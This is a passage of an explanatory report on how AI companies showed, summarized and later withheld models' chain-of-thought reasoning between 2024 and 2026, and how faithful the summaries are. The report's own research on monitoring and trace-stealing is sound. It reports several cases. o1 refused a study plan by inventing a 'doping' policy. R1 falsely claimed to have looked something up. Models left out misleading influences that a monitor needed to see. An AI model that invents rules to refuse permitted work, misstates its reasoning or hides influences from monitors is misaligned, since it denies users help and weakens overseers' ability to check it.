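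Other companies were already showing more of their models' reasoning than OpenAI was. In November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online, free for up to 50 messages a day. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the preview did about as well as o1-preview on several maths and problem-solving tests and, unlike o1, displayed its reasoning steps. Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also displayed theirs, and both were out by 20 December, when Willison listed them in his live blog of OpenAI's o3 announcement.

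### 20 January: R1 shows everything

DeepSeek (2025) released the finished R1 on 20 January. Visitors to its chat website could read the full trace by switching on "DeepThink". Developers could get the trace through the API, according to the press release that Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces in English. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so it couldn't later withdraw access to the trace. Its terms let customers train other models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's prohibited using its outputs to build competing models.

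R1 was also cheaper than o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much. A large part of what o1 customers paid was for hidden reasoning tokens.

The visible trace also had a practical value that benchmark scores don't measure. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which o1 was slightly better than R1 at handling messy web data, but the reviewer still preferred R1 for real applications because R1's mistakes were easier to trace. In one failed experiment, R1's trace showed that the error came from the retrieval component, which fetches data for the model, and not from the model itself. o1 gave the reviewer only a wrong answer and a vague outline of its reasoning.

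### 31 January: o3-mini and the Reddit session

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1. It was smaller than o3 and much cheaper than o1, at $4.40 per million output tokens. It was also the first reasoning model that people could use for free in ChatGPT, so more people would soon see reasoning summaries. OpenAI's release page (OpenAI, 2025) covers speed, cost and test scores but doesn't mention how ChatGPT would display the reasoning.

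That afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and five colleagues spent an hour answering questions on Reddit. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* collected the answers. OpenAI said it would soon show "a much more helpful and detailed" version of the model's thinking, and it credited R1 with changing its view.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company wouldn't show everything because, as Jackson quotes him, "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". He acknowledged that people, "at least power users", wanted to see it, and said OpenAI would look for the right balance.

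Mowshowitz added that o3-mini already showed a lot more than o1 did. Part of the change therefore came with the model's release, before OpenAI announced any update to the display.

### 6 February: the new display

OpenAI announced the update on X six days after the Reddit session. Free and paid ChatGPT users got what OpenAI called an "updated chain of thought" for o3-mini. Paid users also got it for o3-mini-high, a setting that makes the model reason for longer. OpenAI didn't mention o1 in the announcement.

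Users now saw a fuller account of how the model was working through their question instead of a brief overview. Reviewers at TechTalks and TechRadar, a consumer technology site, both found it much more informative, but neither measured its length, so it's hard to say how much longer it was.

OpenAI still hid the raw trace. On the day of the release, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote, "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer" (CoT is short for chain of thought). Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces his post. Developers using o3-mini through the API couldn't see its reasoning tokens either, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

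OpenAI explained to TechRadar how the new display is produced (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*). By its account, the model first reasons freely, then goes back over the raw trace in a "post-processing step", where it removes anything unsafe, simplifies complicated ideas and organizes the result for readability. The same step can translate the text into the user's language. An OpenAI representative gave Jackson much the same account, so the two articles are effectively one source on how the display worked.

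Some of the summarizer's instructions then leaked. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency* reports that OpenAI had left them in an experimental configuration, from which people could extract the full text. The instructions covered how to write, what to include and what to avoid, with several examples to follow. OpenAI had therefore changed at least part of the display by giving a model new instructions for describing the chain of thought.

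Altman said OpenAI tries to keep the summary "quite faithful to the raw one", but this is hard to reconcile with the process the company described. Translating or reorganizing a trace can preserve its content, but removing unsafe passages loses some of it, and simplifying complicated ideas may too. Users had no way to check how closely the summaries matched the raw traces.

OpenAI also gave both publications a new reason for withholding the trace, which was that the raw text was "hard to understand". A week earlier, Weil had put distillation first among the reasons, but OpenAI didn't mention distillation in its statement to TechRadar. If a trace is long or hard to understand, that is a reason to offer a summary, but not to withhold the trace.

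Another reason given in the press coverage seems to be a mistake. Jackson writes that OpenAI had previously shown only summaries "to provide a balanced trade-off between speed and accuracy". That phrase comes from the o3-mini release page, where OpenAI uses it to explain why ChatGPT runs the model at medium reasoning effort, not why it showed only summaries.

### What a reader could follow in the stock problem

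A test of o3-mini by TechTalks' reviewer shows how the extra detail was useful. The reviewer copied a year of monthly prices for the "Magnificent 7", a group of large US technology companies, from Yahoo Finance into ChatGPT, with fragments of web page code still in the text. The reviewer asked how much someone would have at the latest date after investing $140 at the start of every month of 2024, split evenly across the seven stocks.

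Each month's money buys $20 of each stock. If $p_{i,m}$ is the price of stock $i$ in month $m$, and $p_{i,\text{latest}}$ is its most recent price, the investment is worth

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{7} p_{i,\text{latest}} \sum_{m=1}^{12} \frac{20}{p_{i,m}}$$

The formula is simple, and most mistakes would come from handling the data. A model might take a price from the wrong column or count January 2025 as a thirteenth purchase. A heading such as "Calculating the portfolio's value" (an invented example, in the style the reviewer complained about) would be the same whether or not o1 had made one of these mistakes.

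With o3-mini, the reviewer could follow the individual decisions. TechTalks reported on 12 February that the file also contained stocks from outside the group. The display showed the model working out which companies belonged to the seven, which stocks to ignore, how to divide the money and how to find each price at the start of the month. If the model had included an eighth company, it would have put $17.50 into each stock instead of $20, and a reader could have caught the error at that step.

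The TechTalks review compares o1 with o3-mini, so it only partly tests the February update. On 3 February, three days before OpenAI changed the display, the reviewer had already called o3-mini's reasoning "much more detailed" than o1's. The review also doesn't show the two displays side by side.

Graham Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, compared the new version of o3-mini with the launch version. In the days after the model's release, he had criticized it for showing too little of its reasoning next to DeepSeek's model, and he found the new version "a big step forward". The two reviewers don't really disagree about the launch version, since it could easily have shown more than o1 and still much less than R1.

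### Reactions

Some users liked the new display for reasons largely unrelated to checking the model's work. One X post collected by TechRadar called the chain of thought "more endearing and funny than the stiff response". Another welcomed the improvement and asked for examples of how it affected the model's reasoning. Going by OpenAI's description, the change wouldn't have affected the reasoning, because the new step came afterward.

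Others objected that they were still reading a summary, which Brown had acknowledged. Mayo Oshin asked OpenAI to show the full chain of thought, and a user named Conor called the result "disappointing" because it was "not real CoT".

A third group's accusation that OpenAI copied DeepSeek is only partly fair. ChatGPT had displayed summarized reasoning since September 2024, two months before DeepSeek's preview appeared, so OpenAI didn't take the idea of a visible "thinking" panel from R1. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* makes a similar mistake when it describes o3-mini as mimicking DeepSeek by showing itself thinking. If OpenAI took anything from R1, it was the amount of detail, though OpenAI did not show the full trace that made R1's display distinctive.

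TechRadar's headline refers to a "backlash", but the article quotes only a few posts, some of them favourable. The posts show what people objected to, but not how many ChatGPT users minded or even noticed.

### Did competition cause the change?

The best evidence that R1 led OpenAI to change its display is a remark on Reddit, where OpenAI credited R1 in the same answer that promised more detail. The timing fits, since the new display arrived 17 days after R1. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive. TechTalks' reviewer had preferred a model that was slightly worse at the task because its reasoning was visible, and OpenAI could win such customers back without improving its model.

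OpenAI was paying attention to DeepSeek. The day before o3-mini came out, Weil told CNBC that OpenAI's mission was to make sure the United States "wins this race", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025). On Reddit, Altman called DeepSeek's R1 "a very good model" and said he expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in previous years.

However, he may have credited R1 partly as a courtesy to a rival that his audience admired. He was conciliatory that day. He also said that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" over open-source models, though he added that changing this wasn't its highest priority.

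OpenAI may instead have already planned to show more, and R1 may have affected only the timing or how OpenAI described the decision. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had previewed o3-mini in December 2024, and *Reasoning in High Gear* reports that OpenAI maintained it released the model on its original schedule. If so, the release came shortly after R1 by coincidence, and the fuller summaries o3-mini had at launch may have been in preparation for weeks. Shortly after the release, Altman also promised one more "o3-mini goody" and said he thought OpenAI had "saved the best for last", but he didn't say what it was. If he meant the new display, OpenAI may have thought of it as part of the o3-mini launch.

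Brown's post supports this. He recalled that people OpenAI briefed on o1 before its release usually understood its importance when they watched the chain of thought live. People at OpenAI had therefore known since at least the summer of 2024 that visible reasoning impressed those who saw it. They still released o1 with only a brief outline of its reasoning, which suggests that other considerations, probably including distillation, outweighed the appeal.

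When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, it kept its old summarizer, even though DeepSeek's preview and QwQ were already displaying their reasoning. That decision is harder to reconcile with a plan made independently of competitors. Visible traces from rivals evidently weren't enough to make OpenAI change. The finished R1 put much more pressure on the company because it combined a visible trace with open weights, a low price and performance that DeepSeek put on a par with o1.

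The six days between the Reddit session and the update don't settle the matter, because a team could write long instructions for a summarizer in that time or could have had them ready for months. R1 very probably made OpenAI show more, and sooner, than it otherwise would have. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether o3-mini's users would eventually have got something similar without R1.

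Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to show more of the chain of thought. When DeepSeek announced R1, it said the model's larger distilled versions were on a par with o1-mini, which made Weil's worry about distillation harder to dismiss.

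## Why did providers start showing less again?

Providers showed the most reasoning in February 2025, the month OpenAI expanded its summaries. R1's full trace was public, and Google displayed raw thoughts on its AI Studio website. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw thinking visible. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* grouped Claude with R1 and xAI's Grok 3 as models that showed users their traces directly.

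By the end of May, both Google and Anthropic had switched to summaries. The table shows what developers could get from each company's newest models at three dates.

| | End of February 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Full trace | Summary by default, full trace by agreement | Summary on request |
| Google's API | Nothing | Summary on request | Summary on request |
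| Google AI Studio | Full trace | Summary | Unclear, because Google's guides are ambiguous |
| OpenAI's API | Nothing | Summary on request | Summary on request |

OpenAI is the exception because it never offered raw traces to withdraw. Its API customers can now get more information about a model's reasoning than they could when o1 came out.

### Google removes the trace twice

Google first reduced what it showed while OpenAI was preparing to show more. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, Google released an updated version of its first reasoning model (9to5Google, 2025). The API left out the model's thoughts by default, but developers could include them by changing one setting, according to *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, a Google guide from that period.

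Then the setting stopped working. In the forum thread *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, one developer reported running 100 queries and getting no thoughts back. A Google employee promised to ask the team, and later announced, without giving a reason, that Google had decided to show thoughts only in AI Studio. According to the forum's list of related topics, the thread was last active on 11 February, so Google made the change within three weeks of releasing the model.

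AI Studio kept showing the raw thoughts until Google's I/O conference in May, when summaries replaced them. Google also added summaries to the API for the first time. *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) described them as a synthesis of the raw thoughts with headers, relevant details and tool calls. AI Studio users now saw less of the model's reasoning, but API customers saw more, since they had been shown none of it since February.

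Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, made that point to angry developers in the forum thread *Massive Regression* and said Google could explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio. A year later, Google still said in its documentation that the API outputs only the summary.

### Anthropic goes from the full trace to an empty field

Anthropic never promised to keep showing raw thinking. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, its technical report on the model, described the decision to show it as made "for this release". In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic said that visible thinking helped users trust and check answers, helped researchers look for deception, and was often fascinating to read. But it expected the security risks of visible thinking to be more acute with more capable models.

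Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and began showing summaries of their reasoning, written by a smaller model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it needed to summarize only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full.

The longest traces contain a disproportionate share of the text, so this change is bigger than it sounds. Suppose 95 traces out of 100 are 500 tokens long and the other five are 20,000 tokens each. The five long ones then contain 100,000 of the 147,500 tokens, or about two thirds of the total. They would probably also include the hardest problems, where a reader has the most reason to want to see the working.

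Under the stricter policy in Anthropic's current guide, customers never receive the raw trace. Anthropic had therefore cut back again between the two dates, while still offering "summarized" thinking. The April 2026 version of the guide, *Building with extended thinking*, shows one step in this change. Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first token, without the more detailed opening that earlier models' summaries had.

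### When the default changed

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped showing summaries by default before the API did. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, said in April 2026 that the tool had begun hiding thinking from its interface because "most people don't look at it". The setting responsible has the date 12 February 2026 in its name. Hiding the thinking also made the tool faster, because Anthropic didn't have to produce a summary. Users could turn summaries back on.

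In early 2026 Anthropic also gave API customers the option to leave thinking out, which its *Release notes* presented as a way to get faster streaming. Leaving thinking out then became the default with Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which the April guide covers. The change had arrived by 16 April, when Willison (2026), in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, updated his own software to support Opus 4.7 and added a display option for its thinking.

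Anthropic didn't apply the new default to older models, so a developer who relied on the default would have received summaries from Opus 4.6 but not after upgrading to Opus 4.7. Every Claude model released since then has had the new default.

### Full traces by agreement

When Anthropic introduced summaries, customers who needed the raw trace for advanced prompt engineering could ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode" to keep access to it. In its April 2026 guide, Anthropic still invited customers to contact sales "in rare cases" where they needed full thinking from Claude 4 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the guide, still returned its full thinking to everyone.

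The arrangement seems to have lasted at least until June 2026. That month, McCanna reported in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* searching Claude Code's saved sessions for the model's reasoning and finding only an encrypted signature of about 600 characters. After reading Anthropic's documentation, McCanna concluded that getting the full text required an enterprise agreement.

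By November 2026, Anthropic had removed the invitation from the guide's section on summarized thinking. It now says there that no display setting returns the raw trace, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer in the guide's list of models. This doesn't rule out private agreements, but an ordinary customer has no way to get a raw trace from a current Claude model.

### Tighter rules for encrypted reasoning

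In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted what customers could do with the encrypted reasoning blocks they send back with later requests. Anthropic introduced its rules in stages:

- **1 September:** With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began rejecting a returned block if the customer had changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before it. The rule covered accounts created on or after 31 August.
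- **28 September:** Blocks from the new Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked only in the account that produced them, or in a linked one.
- **9 November:** With Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied both rules to every account, old or new.

The dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and, for Fable 5.1, its general release notes. In *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. It says tying blocks to an account also protects any private information in the hidden reasoning that a leaked conversation could otherwise expose.

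OpenAI has extended its safeguards against distillation. Its API discards reasoning when a customer changes model family or organisation, and also when the customer moves to a less capable model. Since GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, the API has also discarded reasoning if the customer edits the earlier conversation or if the code identifying the end user changes.

Both companies already encrypted these blocks, but Anthropic says that a user could still get around its encryption and read Claude's reasoning. It designed the new rules to make that harder. The rules also cause problems for legitimate developers. Programs that rewrite the earlier part of a long conversation to save space may now lose the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns that the model may then use significantly more output tokens, which the customer pays for.

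### Who still shows everything?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as with R1, it cannot hide the model's trace from people who run the model themselves, because their own computers generate every token.

OpenAI, too, lets people read complete traces from one of its models, the open-weight GPT-OSS, while withholding the traces of the models it sells through its API. GPT-OSS was one of the two models whose full traces Boppana and colleagues studied in 2026. OpenAI evidently doesn't object to publishing raw reasoning as such, and a rival has much less to gain from copying a model it can already download.

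People who use a hosted service may not see the trace, even when the model's weights are public, because the company running the service receives it and decides whether to pass it on. In 2025, VentureBeat named R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as transparent alternatives for businesses unhappy with Google's change. Interconnects' remark about Grok 3 dates from early that year. Neither article is evidence of what xAI, or DeepSeek's own website and API, show in late 2026.

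A business can therefore still show the full chain of thought if it can run an open-weight model or find a host that passes on the trace. It is harder to tell whether doing so still wins customers. VentureBeat described visible reasoning as one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's key advantages over o1 and o3, but Google gave up that advantage.

### Which explanation fits which change?

Distillation is the best explanation for the new rules on encrypted blocks, because both companies say so. It probably also explains much of Anthropic's move to summaries, although the company's stated reasons varied. Its announcement mentioned only the length of the traces. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted to keep reasoning visible "while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps*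 (2025) reported that a draft of the announcement gave protecting "competitive advantages" as part of the reason, but the published version doesn't include that phrase.

The sales route also suggests that length wasn't the main problem. Anthropic could have put long traces behind a button anyone could press. Making customers ask let it decide who got them.

"Securing our models" may also have referred to jailbreaks. Anthropic had warned in February that attackers could learn from visible thinking, and it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for earlier models. Both concerns are reasons to withhold the raw trace, but the public statements don't show how much each one mattered.

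Google never gave distillation as a reason in the forum threads. One of its representatives told developers in *Massive Regression* only that product teams sometimes have to weigh many pros and cons. Still, Google's first cut is consistent with a worry about copying. It removed traces from the API, where a program can collect thousands, but kept them for debugging in AI Studio, where a person reads them one at a time. The cut also came just after R1 had drawn attention to distillation, which suggests a connection but is far from proof.

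Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that a "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's original decision to hide its traces was that people would notice how incoherent they were. He said R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. Embarrassment may have played some part, but R1's popularity suggests that messy reasoning didn't put many users off.

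Speed is a much better explanation than distillation for why Anthropic stopped sending summaries by default. Each summary adds only a little delay, but a programming tool may call the model hundreds of times during one job. If each summary added half a second, 200 calls would take an extra 100 seconds. The new default does almost nothing to prevent distillation, because a rival could turn summaries back on with one setting.

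Speed can't explain why Anthropic replaced the raw trace in the first place, since sending it unedited would avoid the summarizer altogether.

Providers showed less in their apps because they wanted a cleaner product. Kilpatrick said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, which Google was building as a general assistant, and Cherny said much the same about Claude Code. This reason applies less well to AI Studio, whose users are developers. Kilpatrick agreed that developers' reasons for wanting raw thoughts made "perfect sense", and said that this was why Google had kept raw thoughts in AI Studio after removing them from the API.

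Weaker pressure from rivals could explain why a company was able to hide its traces, but not why it wanted to. Anthropic and Google changed course in the same week, probably too close together for either to have copied the other. Afterwards, though, customers who wanted raw traces from the three companies' newest commercial models could get them only by special agreement with Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned them to everyone, but it was an older and less capable model. Weaker competition could explain why Google was reluctant to restore raw thoughts despite the complaints, but Google may also have simply judged that few of the customers who wanted them would leave.

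### Did R1's effect last?

OpenAI credited R1 when it promised more detailed summaries, and it still offers summaries in 2026, though API customers have to ask for them. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether they are as detailed as those of February 2025.

The evidence that R1 influenced other providers is weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks after R1, displayed its full trace, so Anthropic may have been responding to R1. But the company cited trust, alignment research and interest as its reasons, and its post doesn't mention DeepSeek. If R1 did influence Anthropic, the effect on new models lasted only until Claude 4 came out three months later.

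Google had made its model's thoughts available before R1's final release and removed them from the API shortly after it. R1 may have encouraged the removal, because its release made visible reasoning popular but also included six small models that showed how much a developer could gain by training on such reasoning.

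## What does a summary keep, drop and change?

A summarizer makes a trace easier to read by leaving most of it out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* defines legibility as whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its answer. The paper applies both terms to raw traces, but they also suit summaries, which are usually more legible than the trace but have less coverage.

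It is hard to find out how much of a model's reasoning a commercial summary leaves out. Anthropic tells developers that summarization preserves the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but doesn't cite a test or define a key idea. Altman called OpenAI's summaries "quite faithful", also without citing a test.

### Six kinds of departure

The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes parts of several real traces. In one, a user requests a study plan, apparently to apply to a Chinese university. o1 infers what the user probably wants, then considers whether such a plan counts as "the final result of some evaluation" and concludes, "I'd guess: yes, definitely." It classifies writing the plan as "doping", meaning academic cheating, and refuses in one sentence. OpenAI had no rule requiring this refusal and classed the case as a hallucinated policy.

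OpenAI shortened this trace for publication and marked each cut with a note in angle brackets. A reasoning summary has no such marks, so readers can't see where the omissions are. A summary such as "I considered the request and decided not to help" would be accurate, but it would omit the invented rule, the most useful thing in the trace.

A summarizer can also soften a passage, such as by changing "It's doping" to "there may be academic integrity concerns". It can drop doubts too, which makes the model look more certain than it was. For example, it might leave out "I'd guess" and state as fact that universities assess study plans.

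Reordering the steps in a chain of thought can change the apparent reason for a decision. o1's reasoning began with the study plan and reached the objection later. A summary that started with the rule would make it look as if o1 had checked the request against a known policy.

Summarizers sometimes add coherence by supplying connections or reasons that the trace doesn't contain. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) deliberately used a prompt that asked for something similar, to produce a readable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning. The prompt asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, told in the first person "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". If the original reasoning contained only two good reasons, the summarizer had to add a third. The prompt also didn't ask for anything that counted against the decision.

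Translation causes subtler changes. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a Chinese trace from DeepSeek-R1 about whether the actor Raphael Sbarge appeared in the film *Blade*. R1 writes that it needs to confirm this, then continues with a phrase that means roughly "looking it up, I find". The prompt included no source where it could look up the answer. A translator might write "as far as I know" because it sounds more natural, and English readers would then not see that R1 falsely claimed to have looked it up.

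Finally, a summarizer can remove unsafe content, as OpenAI said its post-processing step does. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, warns that their raw traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's safety policies. It tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize such content before users see it. Readers usually lose little when offensive language is removed, but removing a hallucination can hide something important. In the study-plan case, the hallucination was the stated reason for the refusal.

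### The strawberry cipher

One of the raw traces OpenAI published with o1-preview in 2024 shows the model solving a cipher. The puzzle explains that "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" means "Think step by step", and asks for the meaning of a longer message. Every two letters of the cipher stand for one letter of the original. To decode a pair, number the alphabet from 1 to 26 and take the average:

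$$\frac{\text{O} + \text{Y}}{2} = \frac{15 + 25}{2} = 20 = \text{T}$$

According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the model went through dozens of steps and changed tactics several times before it arrived at "There are three R's in Strawberry."

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) includes a prompt for summarizing R1's traces that asks for the key events and outcomes in under 100 words. Given the cipher trace, a summarizer with that prompt might write something like this invented example:

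> Each cipher word has twice as many letters as the word it stands for, so two letters must stand for one. Averaging the two letters' positions in the alphabet gives the right letter. For example, O and Y give T. The decoded message is "There are three R's in Strawberry."

The table compares this summary with some of the steps in the trace that OpenAI published.

| Step in the raw trace | Type of step | Does it survive? |
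|---|---|---|
| Counts the letters in both phrases and gets 30 and 15 | Check | Partly, as "twice as many letters" |
| Writes "Hmm" and goes back to how the puzzle words its example | Doubt | No |
| Suggests an assigned code, perhaps using columns of letters | False start | No |
| Wonders whether the cipher is more complex | Doubt | No |
| Notices that the first cipher word has 10 letters and "Think" has 5 | Useful observation | Yes |
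| Subtracts 15 from 25, gets 10 and rejects the idea | False start | No |
| Considers combining the numbers in some other way | Tentative idea | Only as the average, which worked |

Everything in the summary is correct, and it is more useful than the trace to someone who wants to learn how the cipher works. But it omits both false starts and both doubts, which makes it look as if the model went directly from the letter count to the answer. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with a harder cipher would want to know how much of its success came from trial and error.

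A different prompt could have kept the failures in the summary. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) contains several prompts for condensing traces. One tells the summarizer to use at most seven steps and remove "failed or irrelevant attempts". Another tells it to describe the mistakes, why they were tempting and how to avoid them. Applied to the cipher trace, the first prompt would probably produce something like the invented summary, while the second would make the failed subtraction one of the summary's main points.

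### Choices and mistakes

When the summarizer leaves out a failed attempt under the seven-step prompt, it is following instructions. It makes a mistake if it reports a step the model never took, drops a "not", or presents an abandoned method as the one that worked. A reader who has only the summary can't tell which changes were intended and which were mistakes. Even a reader who also has the original reasoning would need the summarizer's instructions to know whether an omission was intentional.

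*ODSA* (2026) describes a system that combines several attempts at a problem. Its summarizer flags any claim that the reasoning doesn't support, without filling the gap. This helps keep the summary from looking more coherent than the reasoning was, although the paper acknowledges that summarizing can still lose detail.

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a model such as GPT-4o to write several summaries of each trace, then used a classifier to discard those that differed significantly in meaning from the original. This filter would have been unnecessary if a strong model always summarized traces correctly. A provider could run the same kind of check, since it has both the traces and their summaries.

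### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI has published tests for unsafe content in summaries, but not for inaccuracy. For the o1 system card, it gave o1-preview a standard set of prompts that a model should refuse. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't. OpenAI also looked for summaries that improperly reproduced training data and found none.

OpenAI interprets the 0.06% as cases where the summarizer "introduced additional harmful content", but the test compares the summary with the answer, not with the trace. If o1-preview listed three poisons in its trace and then refused to name any in its answer, a summary that listed the same three would count as a failure, even though the summarizer had added nothing. OpenAI had trained the summarizer to avoid disallowed content, so a good score partly measures how well it leaves such content out. The card doesn't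 give the rate of disallowed content in the raw traces, so the amount the summarizer removed is unknown.

OpenAI later ran similar tests. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the summarizer scored 0.95 on a measure of how often its output stayed within the company's content policies. That score isn't comparable with the 0.06%, which excludes cases where the answer also broke the rules. For deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long reports, OpenAI summarized the traces with a second model, o3-mini, using a custom prompt. OpenAI's *deep research system card* also describes disallowed-content and safety tests for that summarizer.

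### The R3 ratings

With an open model, anyone can compare the full reasoning with its summary. Anugraha and colleagues did this while preparing training data for R3, a family of models that grade other models' answers. They found that about a fifth of the reasoning traces they had collected from R1 were too wordy or repetitive. When an example ran to more than 4,096 tokens, they had GPT-4.1 mini shorten the trace.

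Five of the paper's authors then rated 84 shortened traces for summary fidelity, which they called faithfulness. A score of 3 meant that the short version captured all the core reasoning, 2 meant that it had minor omissions or a slight change of emphasis, and 1 meant that it omitted key reasoning or introduced incorrect logic. The average score was 2.8.

That average includes a few bad failures. The paper gives the mean and spread of each rater's scores, and one rater's scores for 20 traces had a mean of 2.6 and a spread of 0.8. If the spreads are standard deviations, that rater must have given three or four traces the lowest score. The same calculation for all five raters shows that five to seven of the 84 traces, or 6 to 8%, got the lowest score.

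This was also an easier task than writing a commercial summary. The prompt told GPT-4.1 mini to cut "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops" but keep the same tone, style and progression of thought, so it was editing the trace and didn't need to reorder it or make it read more smoothly. It could leave a Chinese trace in Chinese, and the prompt didn't tell it to remove unsafe material. It also had the complete trace from the start, unlike a summarizer that streams its summary in parts.

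The rating scale was also lenient. Raters looked for core and necessary reasoning, so a summary could omit every false start in the cipher trace and still score 3. The researchers had already discarded the examples in which R1 reached the wrong verdict. The ratings therefore can't show how well a summarizer handles reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which is when a developer most needs an accurate account.

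With open models, researchers can also compare the trace with the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at cases where a model's trace acknowledged that a misleading hint had influenced it. In 55.4% of them, the answer didn't mention the influence. An answer, unlike a summary, isn't meant to report the reasoning, but the result shows that text written for users can easily omit information a monitor needs.

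### An analogy from briefer reasoning

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models to reason in fewer tokens. This is only an analogy for summarizing, because training changes how the model reasons and a summarizer doesn't. But both produce a shorter text, and the study measured what a reader could learn from the shortened reasoning.

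To measure trace faithfulness, the researchers showed a second model a question and the first model's answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a similar question. They did this with and without the trace. If $a_{\text{cot}}$ is the share of correct predictions with the trace and $a_{\text{no}}$ the share without it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

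For example, a trace that raises accuracy from 60% to 72% gains 12 of the 40 available points, so it scores 30%. Some training methods shortened the trace by 40 to 65% without lowering the score. But the score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers, an effect that summarizing a trace can't have.

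The monitorability results are more relevant to summaries. The researchers added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer, and tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could detect the sentence's influence. Monitorability tended to fall more when training had shortened a model's traces by a larger proportion (a correlation of 0.68). The absolute length of the traces was a poor guide. One model whose traces had been heavily shortened still wrote longer traces than another model, but it scored 0.49 for monitorability, compared with the other model's 0.83.

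The influence became harder to see in two ways, both of which resemble what a summarizer can do. In one model's shortest traces, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the misleading sentence in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. Another model still mentioned the colleagues, but the share of cases in which it presented them as confirming its own medical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

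Short traces did much better in a test of whether a model had adjusted its advice to suit the user's opinions. Traces about 70% shorter still revealed the adjustment, often because they began by describing the user's views. A summary might also keep a short statement like this if the summarizer recognizes that it is important.

### Evidence on commercial summaries

No provider appears to have published a measurement of how accurately its summaries represent its traces, and independent comparisons are very rare. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traces were more detailed than the providers' summaries, though they couldn't guarantee that the traces they read were exact copies.

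OpenAI's customers can compare the length of a summary with that of the hidden reasoning, because each reply includes a count of reasoning tokens. If the count is 6,000 and the summary contains 300 tokens, the reasoning is 20 times as long as the summary. But customers can't tell from length alone what is missing. If most of the reasoning is repeated arithmetic, a summary can leave out the arithmetic without losing anything important.

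Sometimes there is no summary to compare. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompt settings. The summary came back empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of calls. The models used between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens on average, so a lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain the blanks, though the setting with the most reasoning had the lowest rate. The study's rates are better evidence than the complaints on OpenAI's forum, because the researchers counted every call and weren't setting out to report a fault. They didn't evaluate the summaries they did receive because they considered them too unreliable.

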